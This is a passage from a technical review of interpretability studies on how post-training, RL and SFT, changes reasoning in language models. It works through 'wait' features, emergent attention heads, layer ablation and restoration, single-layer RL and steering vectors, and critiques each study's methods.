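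Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the hidden state just before the word "wait" appears. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on layer 15 of a distilled Llama 8B model and its base model. They then estimated how much each feature changes the probability of "wait", and studied the 50 that raise it most and the 50 that lower it most. More of the features that lower it than of those that raise it seemed specific to the distilled model. This suggests that distillation also teaches the model when not to reconsider, though they warn that classifying features as specific to one model is unreliable, for the reasons Minder and colleagues give.

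To see what the features do, the researchers added each feature's direction to the hidden states while the model worked on one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. Some of the features that lower the probability of "wait" made the model return to its original approach, express uncertainty or wrap up. Several features that raise the probability made the model produce only strings of "wait wait wait", so they may represent little more than the word. On average, adding the features that raise the probability delayed the first "wait" slightly, which the researchers attribute to steering too strongly.

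They also tested four features on 100 MATH500 problems, adding one feature at a time during the first 100 tokens. Without steering, the model solved 81% of the problems. With three of the features it solved between 79% and 84%, and with the fourth, which raises the probability of "wait", it solved only 61%. All four made the solutions longer, by 21 to 45%. The features can change how the model writes its reasoning, but strengthening them did not clearly help it solve more problems. They may also predate post-training, since Ward and colleagues found a direction in the base model that triggers backtracking in the distilled one.

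### Chosen concepts during RL

Researchers can also choose the concepts in advance. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) collect the hidden states for examples of a concept and describe the region they occupy as a capsule. A capsule is defined by a central direction, the widest angle between it and any example, and the range of the vectors' lengths. Comparing capsules across checkpoints shows whether a concept has rotated, spread out or become more concentrated.

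Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on 500 school mathematics problems and tracked 18 concepts, including arithmetic operations and units of measurement, at five layers. Most concepts barely changed. The clearest exception was "minute", whose region at the last layer narrowed late in training, with its widest angle shrinking from 73 to 66 degrees. A single unusual example can set the widest angle, so this is weak evidence of a general change in the concept. Accuracy on new problems rose only from 51.2% to 53.6%, and they did not test whether the narrower region contributed. The stability of the other concepts fits the high CKA scores after RL.

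### Tracing a circuit by attribution patching

Attention heads are easier to match before and after training than features because they are part of the model's design. Each attention layer contains several parallel heads, each with its own weights for choosing which earlier tokens to read from. Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. Head 3 of layer 5 is therefore the same component throughout training, although its role may change.

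A circuit is the set of components and connections that matter most for some behavior. To measure how much a connection matters, researchers can run the model on two texts, called clean and corrupted. They then repeat the clean run with that connection's signal replaced by the one from the corrupted run, and measure how much the prediction changes. This takes a separate run for each connection, so even a small model requires thousands of runs.

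Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = ( clean output − corrupted output ) · gradient

The output is the vector that one component sends to another, and the gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the receiving component's input. For example, if the two outputs differ by (1.5, 0) and the gradient is (0.4, −1), the estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 + 0 × (−1) = 0.6. One backward pass computes every gradient.

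The estimate can be badly wrong when the prediction responds nonlinearly. Suppose the prediction is σ(x), and replacing the output lowers x from 8 to 0. The prediction falls from almost 1 to 0.5, but the curve is nearly flat at 8, so the estimated drop is only 0.003. Averaging the gradient over many points between the two texts largely corrects the error.

### Heads that enter the circuit

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used this improved method on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and on models trained from it or from a closely related model. They call a head "emergent" if it belongs to the trained model's circuit but not to the original model's. The original model's circuit for AIME problems contained 56 heads.

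| Training | Emergent heads | Where most of them are | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 32 | Early to middle layers | Not tracked |
| SFT | 34 | Middle to late layers | About half appear by step 100, and most stay |
| GRPO, OpenR1 problems | 19 | Spread across layers | Appear and disappear |
| GRPO, school mathematics | 20 | Spread across layers | Appear and disappear |

During GRPO on the OpenR1 problems, the number of emergent heads rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training tries out heads and drops those that don't help. The pattern differed somewhat in Llama-3.2-1B, where the heads from SFT were in early to middle layers and GRPO added many more after step 500. So the position of the new heads depends on the model, and GRPO sometimes adds many.

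A bigger problem is that the circuits come from different texts. For the original model, the clean text opened in its own style, with phrases such as "To determine the molecular", and the corrupted text opened like a reasoning model's answer. For the trained model, the team swapped the two, so the clean text opened with phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem". A head could therefore enter the trained model's circuit because it helps produce a conversational opening.

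Park and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and off, which the prompt controls without changing any weights. With thinking off, the circuit contained many heads that were absent with thinking on. A similar difference between an original and a trained model is therefore not enough to show that training changed the heads. Researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of the text by building both circuits from the same pair of texts.

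A head counts as emergent if its effect rises from just below the cut-off for inclusion in a circuit to just above it, even though its role has hardly changed. If GRPO makes only small changes, heads near the cut-off could enter and leave the circuit without any search taking place.

To test whether the emergent heads matter, the team removed five to ten at a time by setting their outputs to zero. They also removed heads found only in the original model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for trivia questions. The table shows the percentage of problems that two distilled models solved.

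| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Original model's heads | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

These results don't support a special role for the emergent heads. AIME has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem. In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME score by four problems. In the 1.5B model, removing the original model's heads lowered the AMC score more than removing the emergent heads did. The experiments also lacked a comparison with randomly chosen heads.

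Setting a head's output to zero can give misleading results because it also removes the part of the output that is the same for every text. Later layers may rely on that constant part, so removing it can break the model regardless of what the head does for reasoning. In a pilot test on the 1.5B model, Park and colleagues instead replaced each head's output with its average. The AMC score fell from about 60% to about 50% whether they did this to the emergent heads or to the original model's heads.

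Removing the SFT heads had a much larger effect, and scores on all three tests fell almost to zero. However, the scores listed for the intact model match those of the original model before SFT. If the team removed the heads from the original model, the heads were already essential before SFT, and only their place in the circuit was new.

The team got inconsistent results when they changed the strength, in the original model, of the attention heads that appeared during GRPO on school mathematics. Halving the heads' outputs raised the MATH score from 56.0% to 63.0%, but increasing them by 30% also raised it, to 60.2%. Both changes lowered the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%. It is hard to see what role in reasoning would explain these results.

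### Stronger and more varied activity after RL

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) summarised the connections between all the attention blocks and MLPs in a model, whereas circuits keep only the most important connections. They used attribution patching to estimate how much removing each connection would change the model's loss on its own solution. They compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, using only problems that both models in a pair had solved with answers of similar length.

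The team measured activation intensity as the average size of these effects. Information complexity is the entropy of their distribution, which is low when most effects fall within a narrow range. Kurtosis is high when a few connections have extreme effects. The table shows how each measure changed on MATH problems when the team analysed a stretch of text one tenth as long as the average answer. PPO is an older RL algorithm than GRPO.

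| Models | Training | Intensity | Complexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | +19% | +44% | −38% |
| Mistral | PPO | +14% | +48% | −32% |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | +24% | +77% | −28% |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | −1% | −16% | −11% |

The results for the three RL pairs agree at this setting and, with some exceptions, on two other mathematics datasets and with different lengths of text. The patterns of effects also became less similar from one problem to another. After DPO, intensity hardly changed and kurtosis consistently fell, while complexity rose in some tests and fell in others.

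The name "activation intensity" is slightly misleading. The estimated effect is a component's output multiplied by a gradient, so it can grow because later layers have become more sensitive, even if the output is no stronger. Complexity and kurtosis may not be independent findings. If the bins of the distribution cover the full range of effects, a few extreme values will stretch that range and put most other values into a few bins, which lowers complexity and raises kurtosis together. Complexity here is also different from variety in the model's answers, which RL often reduces.

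Zhang, Hao and colleagues suggest that RL strengthens pathways the model rarely used because it makes the model explore many of its own solutions, whereas DPO learns from a more fixed set of answers. This is plausible, but the study includes only one DPO pair, which also started from a different model than the RL pairs. The developers of that DPO model trained it in rounds with updated data, so it is not a clean test of learning from fixed answers.

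To test the idea, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL on school mathematics at two sampling temperatures, 0.6 and 1.0. A higher temperature makes the model's choice of tokens more random. Intensity and complexity rose further at 0.6 during the middle of training, and accuracy ended at 51.2%, compared with 36.5% at 1.0. The team treats this as evidence that the internal changes cause the improvement. But temperature also affects the quality of the answers the model learns from, and better learning could produce both the internal changes and the higher accuracy. A direct test would have to change the connections while keeping the training the same.

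## Removing or restoring layers

Because a language model has only a few dozen layers, researchers can also remove each one in turn and measure how much worse the model does, without first choosing which features or heads to study. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, did this for two families of models and found that the same few layers were critical to mathematics before and after post-training. Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance*, compared RL with SFT and concluded that RL "fundamentally restructures" how models process reasoning problems. The two papers' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Neither experiment shows where a model learned to reason, because a model can depend heavily on a layer that post-training barely changed.

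### What each intervention tests

In zero ablation, researchers set all of a layer's attention and MLP weights to zero, so the layer adds nothing to the residual stream. In mean ablation, they replace the layer's contribution to the residual stream with its average over many texts. In restoration, they reset the layer's weights to their values before post-training and leave the other layers unchanged.

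Suppose the right answer is yes half the time and no the other half. Before post-training, a layer adds (5, 0.8) to the hidden state when the right answer is yes and (5, −0.8) when it is no. After post-training, it adds (5, 1) and (5, −1).

| Intervention | What the layer now adds | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Nothing | Can the model do without this layer? |
| Mean ablation | (5, 0) every time | Does the model need what this layer works out about the particular text? |
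| Restoration | (5, 0.8) or (5, −0.8) | Does the model need the change that post-training made here? |

Zero ablation could break this model just by removing the constant 5. The tests of single heads by Park and colleagues have the same weakness.

Only restoring a layer's old weights tests what the model learned there during post-training. For example, a base model might work out sums in layer 10, and post-training might change only layer 20, which now makes the model check its work. Removing layer 10 would ruin the model's mathematics both before and after post-training, but restoring its old weights would do nothing, because post-training never changed them. Removing layer 20 might lower the model's score by only a few points, even though the new skill is in that layer.

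Removing one layer at a time can also miss layers that matter. If two layers do the same job, the model can lose either one without performing worse.

### The same few layers before and after post-training

Nepal and colleagues used zero ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. For each family they tested the base model and versions trained by instruction tuning, distillation and RL. Every model wrote out solutions to 1,000 problems from GSM8K and all 500 in MATH500. For comparison, they asked the models 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA.

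In the Qwen models, removing layer 23 did by far the most damage, and removing its neighbours did somewhat less. In the Llama models, the critical layers were 15 and 18. Removing a critical layer lowered mathematics accuracy by 60 to 80%, and the pattern was similar at all five difficulty levels. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the largest drops were 10 to 30%. Nepal and colleagues at first described factual recall as having no critical layers, but the conference abstract of *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* mentions only "relatively smaller drops".

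Removing certain layers near the input (layer 1 in Qwen, the first two in Llama) left the models unable to write coherent text, so these layers have no special link to mathematics. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23.

The team printed two wrong answers in which a model missing a critical layer planned the solution sensibly but got the divisions wrong. The problem says that Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and asks how many hours she will take to read 120 pages. Without layer 23, the base Qwen model correctly calculated that Joy reads 0.4 pages a minute and set out to divide 120 by 0.4, but it gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, the base Llama model calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

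These two examples suggest, but don't prove, that the critical layers do arithmetic and not reasoning in a broader sense. The position of the Llama layers also fits this, because Yan's probes began to recover sums at about the same depth in the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Testing problems that need long arguments but no calculation, such as logic puzzles, would show whether layers 15 and 18 matter beyond arithmetic.

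The larger losses on mathematics could also come partly from the number of steps. If removing a layer makes a model get 20% of its steps wrong, it will miss 20% of one-step questions and 74% (1 − 0.8⁶) of six-step questions. This alone would produce roughly the gap between TriviaQA and the mathematics problems. However, it would not explain why layer 23 stands out on one task and not on the other, so the critical layers probably have some special role in mathematics.

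The team also removed attention and the MLP separately in the instruction-tuned models. At layer 23 in Qwen and layer 15 in Llama, both parts contributed to the loss. At layer 18 in Llama, removing the MLP did almost as much damage as removing the whole layer, while removing attention had little effect. So critical layers can perform different kinds of computation, even within one model.

Nepal and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens an existing structure and does not create new reasoning layers. Their results count against the idea that post-training moves the essential calculations elsewhere or builds a backup for them. But a model that has learned to plan better or check its work still has to divide 120 by 0.4, so its arithmetic layers would stay critical wherever in the network it had learned the new skill. The word "forged" in the title also goes a little beyond the evidence,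 since the team tested no checkpoints from pretraining. The layers were critical in the base models, but they could have become so as late as mid-training.

### How tokens regroup near the critical layers

To see what might be happening in these layers, the team looked at which tokens have similar hidden states. They ran one long text through each model and sorted the tokens' hidden states into 50 clusters, first at layer 0 (the output of the first layer) and then at every later layer. They compared each later grouping D with the first grouping C by normalised mutual information:

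NMI = I(C, D) / [ ( H(C) + H(D) ) / 2 ]

H is the entropy of a grouping, and I is how much information a token's cluster in one grouping gives about its cluster in the other. For example, layer 0 might split the four tokens 3, 7, + and = into a cluster of numbers and a cluster of symbols. If a later layer does the same, NMI is 1. If it puts 3 with + and 7 with =, a token's old cluster gives no information about its new one, and NMI is 0. If it separates 3 from the other three, NMI is about 0.34.

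In a text of 14 mathematics problems with their solutions, NMI fell sharply between layers 20 and 25 in the Qwen models and between layers 13 and 18 in the Llama models, both before and after post-training. It stayed roughly level in a text of 20 trivia questions with their answers. Nepal and colleagues suggest that early layers group tokens by type, and that the critical layers mix the types because solving a problem requires relating numbers to operations.

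The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it is best treated that way. The drop covers about six layers in each family, including some that did not stand out when removed, such as layers 16 and 17 in Llama. The two texts also differ in much more than whether they involve reasoning. The researchers note that trivia questions contain fewer kinds of token, which alone could keep NMI level. A useful control would be a text with many numbers and symbols but no problem to solve, such as a price list.

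### The critical depth varies with the model and the test

Other groups have removed layers and found losses at different depths. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found that Qwen3-8B's largest losses on GSM8K came from removing layers 6, 23 and 35 (the last layer), with the worst over 50 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, early and middle layers mattered most. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, used the same approach on a base model that handles both images and text. Its accuracy on written mathematics problems depended mainly on the last third of its layers. Layer 23 of Qwen2.5 is also in the last third of that model.

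The results also depend on how researchers score the answers. Song and colleagues removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When they compared the probabilities the models gave each option, only the earliest layers seemed important. When the models had to write an answer, removing middle and later layers also seriously hurt performance. Researchers who relied on option probabilities could easily conclude that most of the network is dispensable.

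### RL and the deeper layers

Rahman and colleagues used mean ablation on DeepSeek-Math, a family of models trained for mathematics, and found a different pattern. In the RL models, the deeper a layer was, the more the model depended on it, whereas the SFT models depended on all layers about equally.

The RL result is compatible with the stable critical layers in Qwen and Llama. Suppose that removing each of five layers in turn lowers a model's score by 10, 10, 60, 10 and 10 points before RL, and by 6, 8, 60, 12 and 16 points afterward. The third layer is critical both times, but the model depends more on its later layers after RL. Nepal and colleagues looked for the layers that matter most, while Rahman and colleagues looked for a trend across all of them.

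Their results for SFT are harder to reconcile. The distilled Qwen and Llama models had learned their reasoning from SFT alone, but they still depended far more on layer 23, or on layers 15 and 18, than on most others. Song and colleagues tested the same distilled Llama model and also found very uneven losses, although removing deeper layers harmed it slightly less than it harmed the base model. DeepSeek-Math may have no layer as critical as these, or the difference may come from the ablation method. If a critical layer's contribution is largely the same for every text, zero ablation will do great damage and mean ablation very little. Running both kinds of ablation on all three families would show which explanation is right.

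"Fundamentally restructures" is a strong description of a change in how much the model depends on each layer, especially since RL barely changed the hidden states or weights that Runwal and colleagues compared. Greater dependence on deeper layers is still plausible, but it could come from using the same computations slightly differently rather than from solving problems in a new way.

### Reading correctness from the hidden states

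Rahman and colleagues also found that probes tended to predict whether an answer was correct more accurately from RL models than from SFT models. They tested the probes on artificial mathematics questions and balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers, so a probe could not do well just because one model was usually right. They take this to mean that RL gives models clearer, better-structured representations.

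*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports a similar result for a related property, whether a problem is solvable. Probes distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems better in reasoning models than in ordinary instruction-tuned ones across the depth of the network. Probe accuracy usually peaked in the middle or later layers, for example at layer 16 in an 8B Llama model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because models can also become reasoning models through distillation.

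A probe for correctness may mostly be detecting how hard the problem is, rather than anything private to the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tried to predict a model's success on mathematics problems from other models' hidden states. On MATH, this worked about as well at every depth as using the model's own hidden states. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, the other models' hidden states were usually better.

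This suggests another reason why probes might work better after RL. If half the problems are easy and a model solves all of those and no others, a probe that reads only difficulty will always predict the model's success correctly. If the model instead fails 20% of the easy problems, the same probe will be right only 90% of the time. RL makes a model more reliable on problems it usually solves, so it could improve the probe's accuracy without changing how the model represents difficulty. Rahman and colleagues could check this by predicting each model's success from the hidden states of a third model. If predictions were still more accurate for the RL model, better representations could not be the cause.

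### Putting the old weights back

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, used restoration to find which layers' changes a fine-tuned model needs. They trained LLaMA-3-8B to answer short factual questions, such as which country a place is in. They used five training sets, grouped by how often the base model could already complete the facts correctly. After SFT, they restored four neighbouring layers at a time. The table shows average accuracy on new questions. The unrestored scores are for models trained on 240 examples, which appear to be the same models whose layers were restored.

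| How often the base model knew the training facts | Nothing restored | Layers 0–3 restored | Any one block from 4 to 27 restored | Layers 28–31 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 9.8 | 55.1–57.1 | 57.6 |
| Up to 25% | 58.0 | 21.6 | 57.8–58.2 | 58.0 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 53.8 | 56.5–59.5 | 34.7 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 2.8 | 59.1–59.4 | 50.8 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 4.0 | 53.1–54.0 | 47.3 |

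Restoring layers 0 to 3 destroyed performance in four of the five models. Restoring any middle block made almost no difference, and restoring the last four layers hurt three models. Ye and colleagues conclude that the lowest layers matter most for maintaining the model's behavior.

These layers probably had not stored the facts. Training consisted of only 30 updates, with 240 examples in batches of eight, and the test questions were about facts that the model had not seen during SFT. The way the team grouped the test questions also implies that the base model already completed between 30 and 50% of these facts correctly, averaged over the five groups. Restoring layers 0 to 3 brought the model closer to the base model, yet accuracy usually fell far below that range.

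One possible explanation is that, because SFT trained all the layers together, the upper layers may have adapted to the new output of layers 0 to 3 and become unable to use the old output. Du and colleagues' results count somewhat against this, because their post-trained models could usually use hidden states copied from the base model. However, they copied only one hidden state at a time, which is a much smaller change than restoring whole layers. A general mismatch between old and new layers should also have caused some trouble when Ye and colleagues restored layers 4 to 7, since the twenty-four layers above those had been trained too.

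The prompt format may explain why only the lowest layers were so important. During SFT and in the test, each question had a special marker before and after it, and the test allowed at most 16 tokens for an answer. The lowest layers may have learned to recognise the markers, and the last layers to give the answer immediately. These would be skills rather than knowledge or reasoning, and a model missing either one could know the answer and still fail the test. The base model's facts came from completing ordinary sentences, so its score on the marked questions could be much lower than 30%. Testing the untouched base model on those questions would show whether the restored models had only lost the format or were doing worse than the base model.

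A second experiment by Ye and colleagues gives clearer evidence that mixing old and new weights can break a model. They restored individual weights rather than whole layers, starting with those that SFT had changed most relative to their original size. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 59.6% when they restored 10% of the weights, then fell to zero at 40%. On a summarisation test, restoring 60% of the weights gave a score of zero for words shared with the reference summary, though almost any readable summary would share a few. Restoring all the weights would give back the base model, which can write ordinary text, so these failures almost certainly come from the mixture.

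The team also concludes that up to 90% of SFT's updates are unnecessary, because restoring a fifth of the weights undid over 90% of the total relative change and often improved factual accuracy. But total relative change comes mostly from very small weights. A weight that goes from 0.0001 to 0.0002 changes by 100%, while one that goes from 0.02 to 0.0202 changes by only 1%, despite moving twice as far. The restored weights could therefore account for most of the relative change but much less of the actual movement.

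Song and colleagues tested restoration on the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to reason. They replaced the attention output matrix with the base model's, one layer at a time. He and Cao had found that this matrix grew more than others during distillation. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 6 percentage points for early and middle layers and changed less for later ones. Replacing the matrices cumulatively from the bottom lowered accuracy by up to 40 points after the first few layers. This drop is larger than the sum of the separate losses for three or four layers, which is consistent with either a mismatch that grows with each replacement or layers that can compensate for one another.

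When Song and colleagues did the opposite and put the distilled model's matrices into the base model, accuracy rose steadily as they replaced more layers. Replacing a single layer in the middle of the network also helped slightly. A mismatch can explain why a mixed model does worse, but not why it does better than the base model, so these gains are better evidence that the new matrices contain something useful. The single-layer gains are too small to show that most of it is in one region.

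Researchers can avoid the mismatch by freezing a layer before post-training starts. The other layers then learn to work with its old weights, and any loss of performance in the final model shows what the model could not learn without changing that layer.

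## Training only some of the layers

Researchers can also do the reverse, training one layer and freezing all the others. If the model then improves as much as it does under full training, changing that layer is sufficient for the gain. It may not be necessary, because changing a different layer might also have been sufficient. For example, if layers 12 and 13 can each learn the same skill, training either one alone gives the full gain, and so does freezing either one and training the rest.

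### RL on one layer at a time

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, trained models with RL one layer at a time. They compare layers by a measure they call layer contribution:

layer contribution = ( score after training only that layer − base score ) / ( score after full RL − base score )

Suppose the base model solves 40% of problems, the model with one trained layer solves 58%, and the fully trained model solves 60%. The layer's contribution is the 18-point gain from training it alone divided by the 20-point gain from training all the layers, or 0.9. A contribution above 1 means that training the single layer worked better than training all of them.

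The team tested seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, using GRPO and two related algorithms. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and agent work, in which a model takes a series of actions. Training a single layer could recover most of the gain from training every layer with RL, and in some cases exceeded it. The best layers to train were in the middle of the network, while training layers near the input or output helped much less. Layer rankings were strongly correlated across datasets, tasks, model families and algorithms.

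That agreement is the most convincing part of the result, because random errors would not repeatedly produce similar rankings. A single contribution can be very noisy. If full RL gains only 2 points, a one-point error in the one-layer score changes the contribution by 0.5.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe RL's gains as "highly concentrated" in a few layers, but this is a stronger claim than their measure supports. The measure shows what a layer can learn when no other layer can change, so the layers' contributions need not add up to 1. If ten middle layers each had a contribution of 0.9, the capacity to learn the gain would be spread quite widely. A layer may also learn something different when RL trains all the layers together.

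The two model families are also successive generations from one developer, so their agreement is weak evidence about other models. *Dominant-Layer ZO* reports a related result in several families with zeroth-order fine-tuning, which estimates weight updates by running the model without computing gradients. Training one dominant layer matched or beat training the whole model. That layer was the same across tasks but differed between models. Zeroth-order estimates tend to get noisier as the number of trained weights grows, which favours training fewer. Still, it seems that training one layer can be enough without RL.

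### Gains from length and format

Some of the gain in these experiments may have little to do with reasoning. Suppose a base model would solve 60% of problems if it could finish every answer, but a token limit cuts off a third of its answers, so it scores 40%. RL that only made the answers shorter could raise the score to 60%. Any layer that could make the model finish within the limit would then have a contribution of 1, without having learned any mathematics. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many answers hit the limit, or by retesting every model with a much higher limit.

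Answer format raises the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), RL on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Correcting the format accounted for 29 of those 37.6 points, so a layer that learned only the format would have a contribution of 29/37.6, or 0.77. Format may account for a smaller share of the gain in other Qwen models and in programming or agent tasks, but a high contribution alone does not show that a layer has learned to reason better.

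### One trained vector per layer

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained even fewer parameters. They froze all the original weights and used RL to train one vector, which they added to every token's hidden state at the output of one layer. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32).

The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The models picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, except in the second row. The shares use the formula for layer contribution, with the first row as the base score.

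| Model | Qwen score | Share of full gain | Llama score | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.3 | 0 | 11.7 | 0 |
| Base model, always picking the likeliest token | 24.8 | 0.36 | 21.5 | 0.67 |
| Vector at layer 0 | 35.1 | 0.71 | 21.0 | 0.63 |
| Vector at layer 16 (Qwen) or 9 (Llama) | 40.1 | 0.87 | 24.7 | 0.88 |
| A vector at every layer | 42.9 | 0.97 | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Full training | 43.8 | 1 | 26.4 | 1 |

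The Llama results give Zhang, Hu and colleagues some support outside the Qwen family, since a vector partway up the network again did better than one at the bottom. But the advantage is modest, because even a vector at layer 0 recovered well over half of the gain in both models.

The second row shows that always picking the most likely token, with no training, gave Qwen about a third of the full gain and Llama two thirds. RL may largely be teaching the models to choose tokens less randomly. Sinii and colleagues also found that when the trained models always picked the most likely token, several of the single vectors did as well as a vector at every layer. They suggest that training one vector can find the right mechanism but can't make the model's choices predictable enough.

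A layer can also score low because of the training method. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen scored only about 21, while those at layers 22 and 25 scored 35.5 and 38.2. The team traced the drop to the way layer 25 normalises its input, so the low scores do not show that layers 23 and 24 play no part in mathematics.

#### What the last two layers learned

No layer comes after the last-layer vector to process it, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. In Qwen, it mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the end of each prompt, the base model gained 10 to 11 points without further training. That is about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain and roughly a third of the gain from full training. In Llama, the favoured word was "Step", and the last-layer vector closed less of the gap. These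 opening words may lead the model into a worked solution, which it can then continue as usual.

The vector one layer earlier passes through a single layer before the output. In Qwen, it kept over half of its gain when it bypassed that layer's attention, so a large part of its effect came through the MLP and the output step. In Llama, it kept about 70%. Besides "To", the Qwen vector made words about the process more likely, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", as well as new lines and the marks that begin Python comments.

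#### Different layers, similar effects on the output

To see whether vectors at different layers have the same effect, the team measured how each one changed the network's final hidden state. The average changes from any two layers below the last had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, while the change from the last layer's vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. Vectors trained at many different depths therefore pushed the output in much the same direction.

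Sinii and colleagues conclude that the layers use different mechanisms. As the effect of an early vector passed through the network, it was nearly perpendicular to the vectors that training had found for the later layers. Perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect on behavior, so the team trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither matched the original's performance. The conclusion fits the idea that several parts of the network can learn the same improvement separately.

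One model's vectors also sometimes helped a related model. The Qwen2.5-7B base model's set of vectors, one per layer, gave the instruction-tuned version 55% of the gain that version got from its own set. The set from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the base model 74% of the gain from its own set, but made the instruction-tuned model perform worse than it did with no vectors. Related models evidently share some useful directions, but not reliably enough for their vectors to be interchangeable.

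### Freezing and merging thirds of a model

In their study of visual reasoning, Li and colleagues tested both sufficiency and necessity. They used models that developers had trained with SFT and then RL, following three public recipes. They divided each model's layers into lower, middle and upper thirds.

One score measures reasoning on text-only mathematics. The other, called vision-to-reasoning alignment, counts a problem as solved only if the model gets it right both from the image and from a written description of it. This excludes answers that depend on a shortcut in the picture.

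First, they copied thirds of the RL model into the SFT model. The table gives the change from the SFT model's score in percentage points and always lists the three recipes in the order OpenMMReasoner, MMR1, Revisual.

| Thirds copied from the RL model | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | +2, +10, 0 | −5, +19, +4 |
| Middle | +3, +6, +4 | +2, −4, +5 |
| Upper | +3, +4, +2 | −5, +4, +3 |
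| Lower and middle | +8, +4, +2 | 0, +4, +3 |
| Middle and upper | +4, +5, +3 | +3, +1, +4 |
| All | +6, +8, +3 | 0, +2, +7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that RL's useful changes are in the middle and upper layers, because copying those two thirds improved both scores under every recipe. But copying the lower and middle thirds came within a point of doing the same. The largest gain in the table, 19 points, came from copying the lower third alone, under a recipe where the complete RL model gained only 2. This suggests that merging layers can change a score for reasons unrelated to what the model learned from RL.

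They then repeated RL under the OpenMMReasoner recipe with one third frozen at a time.

| Training | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 21 | 26 |
| SFT, then full RL | 29 | 34 |
| RL with lower third frozen | 31 | 36 |
| RL with middle third frozen | 29 | 38 |
| RL with upper third frozen | 27 | 34 |

The scores don't support the paper's claim that freezing the upper third "eliminates" the improvements. With the upper third frozen, reasoning improved as much as under full RL, and alignment kept 6 of the 8 points it had gained. With the middle third frozen, reasoning improved more than under full RL, but a separate vision score fell from 34 to 25. All the scores are whole numbers, which suggests tests of about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

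Full RL brought little or no gain on the standard image benchmarks, so there was little to lose by training only some of the layers. Full RL raised the score on MathVista from 46.5% to 48.1% and on MathVerse from 37.0% to 37.8%, but lowered it on MathVision from 18.4% to 14.1%.

So improving text-only reasoning apparently did not require training any particular third of the layers. We would expect this if different parts of the network can learn the same improvement. It is more consistent with the one-layer results than with the claim that RL has to change the upper layers.

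### Supervised fine-tuning on one block

Zhao and colleagues found that SFT changes hidden states most in the last layers. They also tested which layers matter by replacing blocks of the base model with the corresponding blocks from the SFT model, and vice versa. Replacing early or late blocks tended to lower scores, while replacing middle blocks sometimes raised them slightly.

The effects were tiny. In one comparison with OLMo2-13B on MMLU, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. Even on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, 0.003 is about 42 answers. Zhao and colleagues point out that the pattern recurs across models and datasets, which is some evidence that it is real. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, so there may be little improvement from post-training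 for the swaps to locate. The late blocks could also do worse because they fit poorly with the layers around them, as the team suggests.

Their second experiment had much larger effects. They divided each OLMo2 model into five equal blocks and trained LoRA matrices in some of the blocks, keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant. These are the scores they report on GSM8K:

| Model | All layers | Best middle blocks | Lowest block only | Highest block only |
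|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 19% | – | – | 13.5% |
| 7B | 28% | 37.5% (second block) | – | – |
| 13B | 27% | 30% (second to fourth) | 22% | – |
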